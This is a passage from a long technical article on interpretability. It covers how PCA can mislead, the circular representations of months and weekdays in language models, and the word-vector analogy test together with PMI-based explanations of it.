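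The layer has twelve separate detectors and never computes an angle, and 63% of the variance lies outside the plane of the circle. The principal components would be the same waves for any similarities that depend only on the distance between two months. The similarity values affect only how much variance each wave has, and the slow waves usually come first when near months are more alike than distant ones.

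The sequence need not be cyclical. In a random walk, every step goes in a random direction, so the only pattern is that each position is close to the one before. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when such a walk is long and has many dimensions, the first few components hold most of its variance. The kth component's share is 6/(π²k²), which gives 61% for the first and 15% for the second. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically.

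They were concerned with plots of a network's weights during training. They compared the random walk with the training of two image classifiers and found that the variances were distributed as in a random walk with drift. A smooth arc in such a plot is therefore poor evidence that training followed a simple path. The same caution applies to hidden states that change a little with every word, so it matters that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the resting states without PCA.

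Neuroscientists face this problem with brain recordings, and Shinn (2023) named these waves "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that methods like PCA optimise a particular statistic, and that intuitive-looking results can mislead. A useful check is to run PCA on equally smooth random data. If the same curves appear, the plot shows little more than the smoothness of the data.

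### Circles of days and months

Language models do represent the months in a circle, and the text they learn from may be enough to explain it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often the names of months occur near each other in Wikipedia. Once adjusted for how common each name is, the frequency depended mainly on how many months apart the two were. This is the same circulant pattern as before. They proved that word vectors learned from such counts have sines and cosines as their principal components. The predicted circle matched both word vectors and the internal activations of large language models. Historical years, which do not repeat, gave open curves like those of the random walk.

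The circle survived even when they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. The order of the months can therefore come from how often they occur near these words. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords in the same way.

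The circle therefore reflects real similarities between the months' vectors, but a model could acquire it from word counts and never use it to work out a date. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use such circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
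|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 shows no sign of having a mechanism for calendar arithmetic, even though it has the circles too and a plot of its principal components suggests such a mechanism. It appears to do no better than random guessing, which would get 7 of the day questions and 12 of the month questions right.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle. They took the activations at the word for the day, kept the top five principal components, and trained a linear probe to map these onto a circle with one angle per day. Then they moved the point from one day to another, such as from Monday to Thursday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. If the model uses the plane, it should now answer "two days from Monday" with Saturday. In early layers, this intervention shifted the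 answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector did. When they moved the point elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

This is good evidence that these models read the day from the plane. It doesn't show that they add by rotating the point around the circle, because a model that looked up the nearest of seven points would pass the same test. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B does the addition. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converts 14 to February.

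They showed this by taking the part of the activation that held the result in one prompt and copying it into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were too high by exactly 100) and never gave a month. The sum was present at the final token by layer 18, but the circle of months could not be found there reliably until layers 22 to 25. The model does represent the sum with circles, but their periods are numbers suited to decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, and none is 12.

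The two studies are compatible, because moving the point for August early on changes the month that the model later adds to, however it does the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

The circle also suggests that points between Monday and Tuesday represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" lay a little closer to Monday and "very late on Tuesday" closer to Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that it represents time. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation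 halfway to the next or previous day, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours.

They also pushed the activation round the ring in equal steps at an early layer. The later layers barely responded near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states. Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation inwards along the line for one of the days rather than into the gap between the two. Gupta and colleagues point out that days take only seven distinct values, so a continuous concept such as color might behave differently.

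### Concepts that are not at right angles

Principal components are always orthogonal, but the directions a network uses for two concepts need not be. Suppose a layer represents formality and politeness along directions f₁ and f₂ that are 60 degrees apart, and that every text scores 1 or −1 on each, independently of the other. The covariance matrix is f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, and its eigenvectors point along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, with variances

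1 + cos 60° = 1.5 and 1 − cos 60° = 0.5.

PC1 lies halfway between the formality and politeness directions, 30 degrees from each, and accounts for 75% of the variance. Formal, polite texts are at one end and informal, rude ones at the other, so a researcher might well name PC1 "register" and not notice that the layer has two separate directions.

If f₁ and f₂ are at right angles but formal texts tend to be polite, with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the variances are again 1.5 and 0.5, and the components again lie along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which has the same form in both cases, so it can't distinguish concepts with overlapping directions from concepts that merely occur together.

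A varimax rotation wouldn't help with the overlapping directions, because it keeps the axes at right angles. If the researcher can name the concepts, subtracting mean activations works better. In the first case, the mean of the formal texts minus the mean of the informal ones is exactly 2f₁, since politeness averages out. In the second case, this difference tilts about 27 degrees towards politeness, unless the researcher chooses equally polite texts for both groups.

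When nobody knows the concepts in advance, the alternative is a method that does not require directions to be orthogonal. Many researchers think that interpreting language models requires such a method. The version of the superposition hypothesis in Engels and colleagues' paper, for example, assumes only that the directions of different features are nearly orthogonal, because they cannot all be exactly orthogonal in a layer with more features than dimensions.

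### The choice of inputs

A principal component depends on the inputs as much as on the network. In the four-word example, every word occurred once and PC1 was exactly the royalty direction. If king and woman occur three times as often as queen and man, most royal words in the sample are male. The covariance between royalty and gender is then −1 instead of 0, which turns PC1 about 17 degrees towards the male end of the gender axis, even though the layer's response to each word hasn't changed.

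A change of prompts can easily move a pattern to different components, as the weekday circle shows. Engels and colleagues used questions about days and found the circle in the top two components at many layers. Gupta and colleagues used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 different hours, and found it in PC2 and PC3. PC1 tracked the hour instead, with 99% of its variance between hours. A plot of the first two components would have shown only one of the circle's two dimensions.

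In larger collections of text, the top component may just reflect where the text came from. Mu and Viswanath made this point about an earlier method that deleted the top component of a set of sentence vectors. If the sentences were headlines, for example, that component might encode what news articles have in common. To avoid this, they computed their components from the whole vocabulary.

Computing the components on one part of the inputs and examining them on the rest guards against accidents of a particular sample, but not against a bias that both parts share. Gupta and colleagues did this with 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The excerpts also differed in much besides the day. Neighbouring days were 0.90 of the ring's radius apart, but activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the radius, so the days overlapped. To find the cause, they made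 seven versions of each excerpt, differing only in the final word, and subtracted the mean activation of the seven from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations separated into seven clusters. The rest of the text had mostly shifted all seven days together, and the subtraction removed that shift.

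## Word-vector differences and the analogy test

Gupta and colleagues subtracted what seven activations had in common, which left mainly the day of the week. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "woman" should likewise leave mostly gender, so king − man + woman should be close to queen, as in the four-word example. This kind of arithmetic has been a standard test of word vectors since 2013. The usual version of the test makes the vectors look much more regular than they are, but stricter measures still find some regularity, especially in grammar.

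### Vectors from counts

Word vectors existed before neural networks were used to compute them. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) computed them with SVD to improve document search. People often search with different words from those in the documents they need, so a search that only matches words misses relevant documents. Two people choose the same main keyword for a well-known object less than 20% of the time.

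Latent semantic analysis starts with a table of word counts, with one row per word and one column per document. It applies SVD to this table and keeps only the 100 or so largest singular values, which gives every word and document about 100 coordinates. A query's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and the search returns the documents with the highest cosine similarity to it.

Deerwester and colleagues demonstrated this on the titles of nine technical memoranda, five about human-computer interaction and four about graph theory. Two of the five relevant titles, including "The EPS user interface management system", share no words with the query "human computer interaction". With two factors, all five relevant titles had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the query, and none of the graph theory titles did. SVD connects the EPS title to the query indirectly, because "user" and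 "system" occur with "computer" in another title.

On 1,033 medical abstracts, the average precision (the share of returned documents that are relevant) was 0.51, against 0.45 for matching words directly. On 1,460 information science abstracts, it was only 0.11 for both methods. Precision on the medical abstracts rose from 0.25 with 10 factors to 0.52 with 100, so the weaker factors also carried useful information, as Elman's eleventh component did.

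These vectors show which words and documents are about similar things, but not what any single factor means. Deerwester and colleagues deliberately did not try to interpret the factors or rotate them to make them more meaningful. They also noted that each word is represented by only one point, so the vector for "bank" is a weighted average of its different meanings and may not resemble any of them.

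Psychologists had already used such spaces to model analogies. In 1973 David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson placed animals in a space according to how similar people judged them to be. To complete "a is to b as c is to ...", their model takes the step from a to b and applies it at c, which gives the fourth corner of a parallelogram. People tended to choose animals near that corner.

### The analogy rule

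Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, applied the parallelogram to vectors from a recurrent language model. Like Elman's network, this model reads one word at a time and predicts the next. Its hidden activations are

s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t − 1)),

where w(t) is the current word, written as a list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and s(t − 1) is the previous hidden state. U and W are weight matrices, and f squashes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying U by a list with a single 1 picks out one column of U, and this column is the word's vector. It is therefore a list of weights rather than an activation vector. It contains what the word adds to the hidden layer wherever it occurs, whereas the activations that Elman studied also depend on the words before it.

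Mikolov and colleagues trained their networks on 320 million words of broadcast news with a vocabulary of 82,000. To complete "a is to b as c is to ...", they scaled all vectors to length 1, computed

y = b − a + c,

and returned the word whose vector had the greatest cosine similarity to y.

The analogy test has 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to better as rough is to ..." and "see is to saw as return is to ...". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with latent semantic analysis of the same text for comparison.

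| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent semantic analysis, 320 numbers | 11.3 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Latent semantic analysis, 640 numbers | 9.6 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| Recurrent network, 320 numbers | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Recurrent network, 640 numbers | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| Several networks combined, 1,600 numbers | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

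An answer counts as correct only if it is the exact word, so guessing would score a small fraction of a percent. Latent semantic analysis was probably at a disadvantage here because it uses word counts per document, which reflect a text's topic but ignore word order, and grammar shows mainly in the neighbouring words.

To test meaning, Mikolov and colleagues used an existing test with 69 relations. Each relation comes with three or four example pairs, such as clothing and shirt, and the task is to rank other pairs, such as dish and bowl, by how well they fit the relation. The combined vectors reached a rank correlation of 0.275 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system and 0.149 for latent semantic analysis. King − man + woman appeared in the paper only as an illustration, since none of the 8,000 questions was about gender.

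### The same regularity without a network

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the rule in a way that makes it less mysterious. If all vectors have length 1, the cosine similarity between y and a candidate word x is x · (b − a + c) / ‖y‖. The length of y is the same for every candidate, so the winner is the word with the largest value of

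cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c).

For king − man + woman, the rule favors words similar to "king" and "woman" and unlike "man". One very high similarity can decide the result. When Levy and Goldberg asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", the answer was Mosul, another Iraqi city. With one set of vectors, the similarities were as follows:

| Similarity | Mosul | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| To England (added) | 0.031 | 0.049 |
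| To Baghdad (added) | 0.244 | 0.206 |
| To London (subtracted) | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Result | 0.244 | 0.217 |

Iraq is the better match for England, as it should be, but the similarities to Baghdad are much larger and outweigh this. Levy and Goldberg therefore proposed multiplying and dividing instead:

cos(x, b) cos(x, c) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001).

(The 0.001 prevents division by zero.) The score now depends on the proportions between similarities. Iraq's similarity to England is more than one and a half times Mosul's, and Iraq scores higher, at 0.259 to Mosul's 0.236.

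These figures come from count vectors, which use neither a neural network nor SVD. Each number stands for one neighbouring word at one position, such as "majesty" directly before the target word. Its value is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance, with negative values set to zero. Levy and Goldberg compared these vectors with 600-number vectors from word2vec, a simpler neural method that Mikolov and others published in 2013. Both methods used about 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the 8,000 grammar questions and to the Google set, which has 19,544 questions about 14 relations in grammar and meaning.

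| Rule | Vectors | Grammar questions | Google set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | word2vec | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Adding | Counts | 29.0 | 45.1 |
| Multiplying | word2vec | 59.1 | 66.7 |
| Multiplying | Counts | 56.8 | 68.2 |

With the better rule, the count vectors do about as well as word2vec. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the regularity is already in the co-occurrence counts and that the network preserves it. Karkada and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about the circle of months.

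Each entry in a count vector is also labeled with a context word, so a researcher can look up which contexts two words share. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for "woman" and "queen" entry by entry. Most of the largest products were for entries labeled with the names of queens, such as Adeliza and Ketevan. For "queen" and "king", the entries with the largest products included "majesty" and "uncrowned".

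A stricter rule picks the word x for which x − c points most nearly in the same direction as b − a. With word2vec vectors, this rule correctly answered only 9.3% of the grammar questions and 14.5% of the Google set. Levy and Goldberg explain that it ignores how far x is from c, so for "man is to woman as king is to ..." it may return a feminine word unrelated to royalty. The rule worked better than adding on the test with 69 relations, which supplies a short list of related candidates. Mikolov and colleagues had used the stricter rule on that test, as they confirmed to Levy and Goldberg, but did not mention it in their paper.

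### The excluded words

Mikolov and colleagues' formula searches the whole vocabulary, but in practice most studies leave out the three words in the question. Suppose king is at (2, 0), queen at (2, 1), and woman − man is (0.1, 0.3). Then

king − man + woman = (2.1, 0.3).

This point has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with king and 0.95 with queen. The nearest word is king, and the search returns queen only because it excludes king.

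Unless the input words are excluded as answers, the word nearest to b − a + c is almost always one of them. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested word2vec vectors on the Google analogy set without this exclusion. The nearest word was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. With the exclusion, the same vectors averaged 60% accuracy.

In the example, woman − man is less than a third as long as queen − king, so the step is too short. That is not the usual cause. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that the difference vectors for one relation have similar lengths, but their directions differ too much. We can work out how close the directions have to be. Suppose the correct answer is d and all the word vectors have length 1, and write p for b − a and q for d − c. The sum c + p is closer to d than to c if

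(c + p) · (d − c) > 0, or p · q > 1 − c · d.

The squared length of q is 2 − 2(c · d), so the right-hand side is ‖q‖²/2. If p is as long as q, the left-hand side is ‖q‖² cos(p, q), and the condition becomes

cos(p, q) > 0.5.

The two difference vectors must therefore be less than 60 degrees apart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) just for the answer to rank above c. In Fournier and colleagues' word2vec vectors, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors was 0.3 for grammatical endings and 0.2 or less for other kinds of relation. These values are far higher than for random words, but too low for the arithmetic to work unless c is excluded as an answer.

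Excluding the input words can also produce misleading answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", the search cannot return "doctor", so it must return another word even if the vectors associate doctors equally with both sexes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, therefore argued against using the test to study gender bias. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) applies the rule to whole sentences and evaluates it with and without the exclusion.

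### Right answers for other reasons

Even with the exclusion, the method may find the correct answer only because that answer is close to c. A noun's nearest neighbour is often its plural, so almost any small step from "banana" leads to "bananas". Linzen checked this with two baselines, one that returns the nearest word to c and ignores the other two words, and one that returns the nearest word to b + c without subtracting anything. He used three sets of word2vec vectors that differed mainly in how many words on each side counted as context during training.

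| Context on each side | Full rule | Nearest to b + c | Nearest to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The full rule is clearly better than the baselines, so the difference vectors contribute something. But the best evidence for this comes from the vectors with the lowest score, because their score depends least on closeness. For plurals with the five-word context, the word nearest to c was the right plural 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction, by a − b instead of b − a, still gave the right plural 45% of the time.

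Linzen also reversed the questions. If the step from singular to plural is the same for every noun, the step back must be too, so reversing the questions should not change accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.11 on average. For US cities and their states it fell from 0.69 to 0.17, probably because several cities share one state, so no single step can lead back to all of them. For common capitals it fell from 0.90 to 0.53, although each country has only one capital. Across the 14 relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the baseline that uses only c.

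Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the rule depends on how similar the words are to each other, as do two more accurate methods. They rejected analogies both as a benchmark and as a model of how word vectors represent relations. A 2025 survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, summarises their results and Linzen's as showing that the rule finds the right word less often as the related words become less similar.

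Scores also depend on which questions the test includes. In the Google set, more than half of the questions about meaning involve countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set called BATS, with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. Vectors from GloVe, which uses co-occurrence counts, scored 80.4% on the Google set but only 28.5% on BATS.

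Gladkova and colleagues also made vectors by applying SVD to counts of neighbouring words, much as latent semantic analysis does with counts per document. Their best version averaged 22.1% accuracy. It correctly answered 77% of the questions about capitals and 71% of those about regular plurals, but only 16% of those about exact synonyms and none about the homes of animals (fox and den). It scored 25% on male and female pairs such as actor and actress, which have the same relation as king and queen. A typical mistake was to complete "cherry is to red as potato is to ..." with "potatoes". The search excludes "potato" but not its plural, whose vector is the next closest.

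### Measuring the differences directly

None of this proves that word vectors lack regular differences. Fournier and colleagues argue that the critics had often left it unclear whether they were objecting to the test or to the regularity. Ignoring lengths, they split the score of the correct answer d into three parts:

(c + p) · d = c · d + p · q + p · c.

The term c · d measures how similar the two words of a pair are. The term p · q measures how closely the two difference vectors agree, which is what the test was meant to measure. The term p · c is the same for every candidate. In the word2vec vectors, c · d was by far the largest term, which explains why Linzen's baselines did so well.

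Fournier and colleagues therefore measured the agreement directly with an offset concentration score, the average cosine similarity between all the difference vectors of one relation. A high score could still be misleading, because if countries are in one region and capitals in another, the differences are nearly parallel for any pairing. Suppose France is at (1, 0), China at (1, 1), Paris at (6, 0) and Beijing at (6, 1). The differences from France to Paris and from China to Beijing are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the capitals are swapped, the differences are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their cosine similarity is still 0.92.

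The pairing consistency score corrects for this. For each relation, Fournier and colleagues computed the cosine similarities between the difference vectors of the true pairs. Then they shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing, and computed the similarities again. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen similarity from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 1 means the similarities from the true pairs are always higher, and 0.5 is chance.

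The table gives the results for word2vec on BATS. The "mismatched" column shows the concentration when the first words come from one relation and the second words from another of the same type, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs.

| Type of relation | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, mismatched | Pairing consistency, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (strong, stronger) | 0.295 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
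| Word formation (life, lifeless) | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations (sofa, couch) | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

For facts about the world, unrelated pairs have more nearly parallel differences than the true pairs, so concentration is poor evidence that the vectors represent a relation. Pairing consistency was 0.5 for all the artificial pairs, as expected, and clearly higher for real grammatical pairs, so the regularity that Mikolov and colleagues reported for grammar is real. The evidence is much weaker for most relations of meaning, where pairing consistency scores of 0.559 and 0.539 are only a little above chance. BATS counts male and female pairs among the facts about the world, but these scores are averages over ten relations and don't show how regular gender is.

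The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, answered 36.0% of the inflection questions correctly in the usual test, against 68.6% for word2vec. But Numberbatch had a higher pairing consistency, at 0.924, and also did better without the exclusion, by 22.6% to 9.9%. The vectors that transformers assign to tokens before processing any context show the same regularity, with a pairing consistency for inflection of 0.821 in BERT and 0.651 in GPT-2.

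### Averages, rotations and linear maps

Difference vectors that are only roughly parallel can still have a useful average, because what is peculiar to each pair tends to cancel out. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, showed that averaging over several pairs gives more accurate answers than using a single pair. Fournier and colleagues derived how much closer the individual differences are to the average than to each other. If N difference vectors, scaled to length 1, have an average cosine similarity of m with each other, their average cosine similarity with the mean direction is

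√(1/N + (N − 1)m/N).

With 50 pairs and m = 0.295, the value for inflection, the similarity between a difference and the mean difference is 0.56. It would still be 0.14 if m were zero, because each difference is included in the mean it is compared with. A researcher who reports how well the differences match their own mean should subtract this baseline or compute the mean from separate pairs.

Operations other than adding a vector could also turn "king" into "queen". Suppose man, woman, king and queen lie on a circle at 0, 30, 100 and 130 degrees. A rotation by 30 degrees takes man to woman and king to queen exactly, although woman − man and queen − king point 100 degrees apart. The relation would be regular, but no single difference vector would represent it.

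*Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compares three ways of representing the relations in the Google set with GloVe vectors: adding the mean difference, applying an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and applying a general matrix. Most relations have fewer than 250 pairs, too few to determine a large matrix. Ethayarajh therefore added the mean difference to the vectors of 2,000 random words and found the matrices that best mapped the original vectors to the shifted ones.

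| Relation | Adding the mean difference | Orthogonal matrix | General matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Cities and states | 0.926 | 0.529 | 0.897 |
| Countries and currencies | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.467 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.782 | 0.761 | 0.798 |

The averages are close, so a network that uses word vectors could compute many of these relations by matrix multiplication alone. Ethayarajh suggests that a single transformer attention head could do this.

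The experiment does not show that any relation actually is a rotation like the one on the circle, because the matrices learned to imitate an addition. It is not surprising that a matrix can do so. If every word vector x has the same dot product k with some fixed vector m, then for any vector t the matrix I + tmᵀ/k gives

(I + tmᵀ/k)x = x + t(m · x)/k = x + t,

which is exactly the same as adding t. Real word vectors may come close to this condition if they share a large mean, like the one that Mu and Viswanath subtracted. The accuracies are also likely to be too high for all three methods, since Ethayarajh computed the mean difference from the same pairs that served as the test.

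## Why differences and singular vectors come to carry meaning

Count vectors show the same regularities as word2vec vectors, so an explanation has to begin with how often words occur near each other in text.

### The table behind word2vec

A common measure of how strongly a word w and a context word c go together is their pointwise mutual information (PMI),

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))],

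where p(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs in the text that consist of w and c. The PMI is 0 if the pair occurs as often as chance predicts, and log 15, or 2.7, if it occurs fifteen times as often. The count vectors in the analogy experiments were built from PMI values.

Word2vec learns word vectors without computing such a table. Its most popular version gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the target word (w) and one for when it is a neighbour (c). For each real pair in the text, training adds k fake pairs that match the same target with a randomly drawn neighbour, a method called negative sampling. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

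Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which dot products this training favors. Suppose a pair occurs A times as a real pair and B times as a fake one. Writing x for w · c, the pair contributes

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

to the quantity that training maximises. The derivative, Aσ(−x) − Bσ(x), is zero when σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ = A/B. Since B is k times the number of real pairs that chance predicts, the best dot product is

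w · c = log(A/B) = PMI(w, c) − log k.

For example, if a pair occurs 30 times where chance predicts 2, and k is 5, there are 10 fake copies. The best dot product is log(30/10), or about 1.1, which equals the pair's PMI, log 15, minus log 5. Multiplying the matrix of target vectors by the matrix of neighbour vectors gives the dot products of all pairs, so word2vec factorises the PMI table with log k subtracted from each entry.

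The result is exact only if training can set every dot product independently, which generally takes far more dimensions than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg had 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. With too few dimensions, word2vec can't fit every pair exactly, and its objective gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. SVD weights every cell of the table equally, including the many cells for pairs that never occur, which Levy and Goldberg set to zero because their PMI is minus infinity. With 1,000 dimensions and k = 1, word2vec came within 7.4% of the best possible value of its objective, and SVD within 24.2%. SVD still matched human ratings of word similarity slightly better, but word2vec did better on analogies about grammar. Levy and Goldberg suspect this is because grammar depends more on frequent words such as "the" and "will".

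### From equal ratios to parallelograms

Because p(w, c) = p(w) p(c | w), the PMI is also log p(c | w) − log p(c). If we subtract the row for "man" from the row for "king", the second term drops out:

PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = log [p(c | king) / p(c | man)].

Suppose "throne" is 40 times as likely near "king" as near "man", and also 40 times as likely near "queen" as near "woman". If the two ratios agree in this way for every context word, king − man equals queen − woman in every column, and the four rows form a parallelogram in a space with one dimension per context word. Any linear map L to fewer dimensions preserves it, because

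L(king) − L(man) = L(king − man) = L(queen − woman) = L(queen) − L(woman).

The shift by log k makes no difference, since it cancels in each subtraction.

We still need to explain why the ratios should agree. In real text they agree only roughly. For instance, "bee" is much more likely near "queen" than near "woman", but "king" has no matching insect.

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016) derived the agreement from a model of how text arises. Every word has a fixed position in a space of meanings, and a random walk through this space produces text from words close to its current position. If the words are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors gives their PMI, and deviations from equal ratios stay small. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that an even spread would make the main eigenvalues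 of the PMI table identical, whereas in real text they differ widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, point out that the model gives each word the same vector as target and as neighbour. The PMI table would then contain the dot products of a set of vectors with itself, so it could not have negative eigenvalues, but PMI tables of real text have some.

Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase instead. "King" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words found around "king" are distributed like those found where "man" and "royal" occur together. For the analogy, the pairs to compare are king with woman and queen with man. Let D(a, b) be the logarithm of how many times more often a and b occur together than if they were independent, and D(a, b | c) the same quantity near the context word c. From the definitions, the gap between king − man + woman and queen in column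 c is

log [p(c | king, woman) / p(c | queen, man)]
+ [D(king, woman) − D(king, woman | c)]
− [D(queen, man) − D(queen, man | c)].

The first line is the paraphrase error, which is zero if the same words surround both pairs. The other two lines are zero if the words in each pair are independent of each other, both overall and near c.

This needs no random walk and no assumption about where words lie in space. But the equation holds for any four words with nonzero probabilities, so it doesn't explain why the errors should be small for king and queen. Allen and Hospedales also have to assume that word2vec roughly preserves sums when it compresses the table, because the compression isn't linear. They add that compression can hide errors, so a sum of vectors may end up near a word that is not a paraphrase.

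In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst gave another proof, based on a variant of PMI called co-occurrence shifted PMI. Allen and Hospedales criticised a 2018 version, arguing that the new quantity lacked justification and that four points whose opposite sides are equal in length do not always form a parallelogram. For example, if you fold a paper parallelogram along its diagonal, its sides keep their lengths but opposite sides are no longer parallel. Korchinski and colleagues accept that the parallelogram follows if the ratios are exactly equal and the vectors keep the full PMI table. They ask how well it holds when the ratios are only roughly equal and the vectors have few dimensions.

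### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues treat a word as a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal and female or male, each with the value 1 or −1. In the simplest version of their model, each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by 1 + s if the words share its value and by 1 − s if they don't. The strength s lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between attributes.

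If royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender has a strength of 0.2, "queen" and "king" occur together 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, because they share royalty but not gender. For "queen" and "woman" the factor is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and for "queen" and "man" it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

The eigenvectors of this table correspond to the attributes. One has the same value for all four words, one is 1 for the royal words and −1 for the others, and one separates the genders in the same way. The fourth is the entry-by-entry product of the royalty and gender eigenvectors. Their eigenvalues are, in that order, 4, 4s₁, 4s₂ and 4s₁s₂, where s₁ is the strength of royalty and s₂ that of gender. Korchinski and colleagues make K-dimensional word vectors by keeping the K largest eigenvalues and multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The table of word vectors shows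 the results for two and three dimensions, without a common factor of 2, and the number that a fourth dimension would add.

| Word | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Fourth number |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −√s₁) | (1, −√s₁, −√s₂) | √(s₁s₂) |
| woman | (1, −√s₁) | (1, −√s₁, √s₂) | −√(s₁s₂) |
| king | (1, √s₁) | (1, √s₁, −√s₂) | −√(s₁s₂) |
| queen | (1, √s₁) | (1, √s₁, √s₂) | √(s₁s₂) |

With two dimensions, king and queen have the same vector, so the analogy has no unique answer. With three, king − man + woman is exactly queen. With four, it no longer equals queen. For strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, the fourth number of king − man + woman is −0.95, while queen has 0.32, so the sum is closer to king (a distance of 1.10) than to queen (1.26).

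Taking logarithms removes the problem because the factors for the attributes then add instead of multiplying. The table therefore contains no products of attributes, and its rank is at most d + 1. In the model, analogies based on the logarithm (the PMI) are exact for any strengths once the vectors include all the attributes. Without the logarithm, analogies work well only if all strengths are small and similar. Otherwise, a product of two strong attributes, such as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, takes up a dimension before a weak attribute of strength 0.3 does.

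Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogy set. Vectors from the logarithm of the ratios solved analogies more accurately than vectors from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

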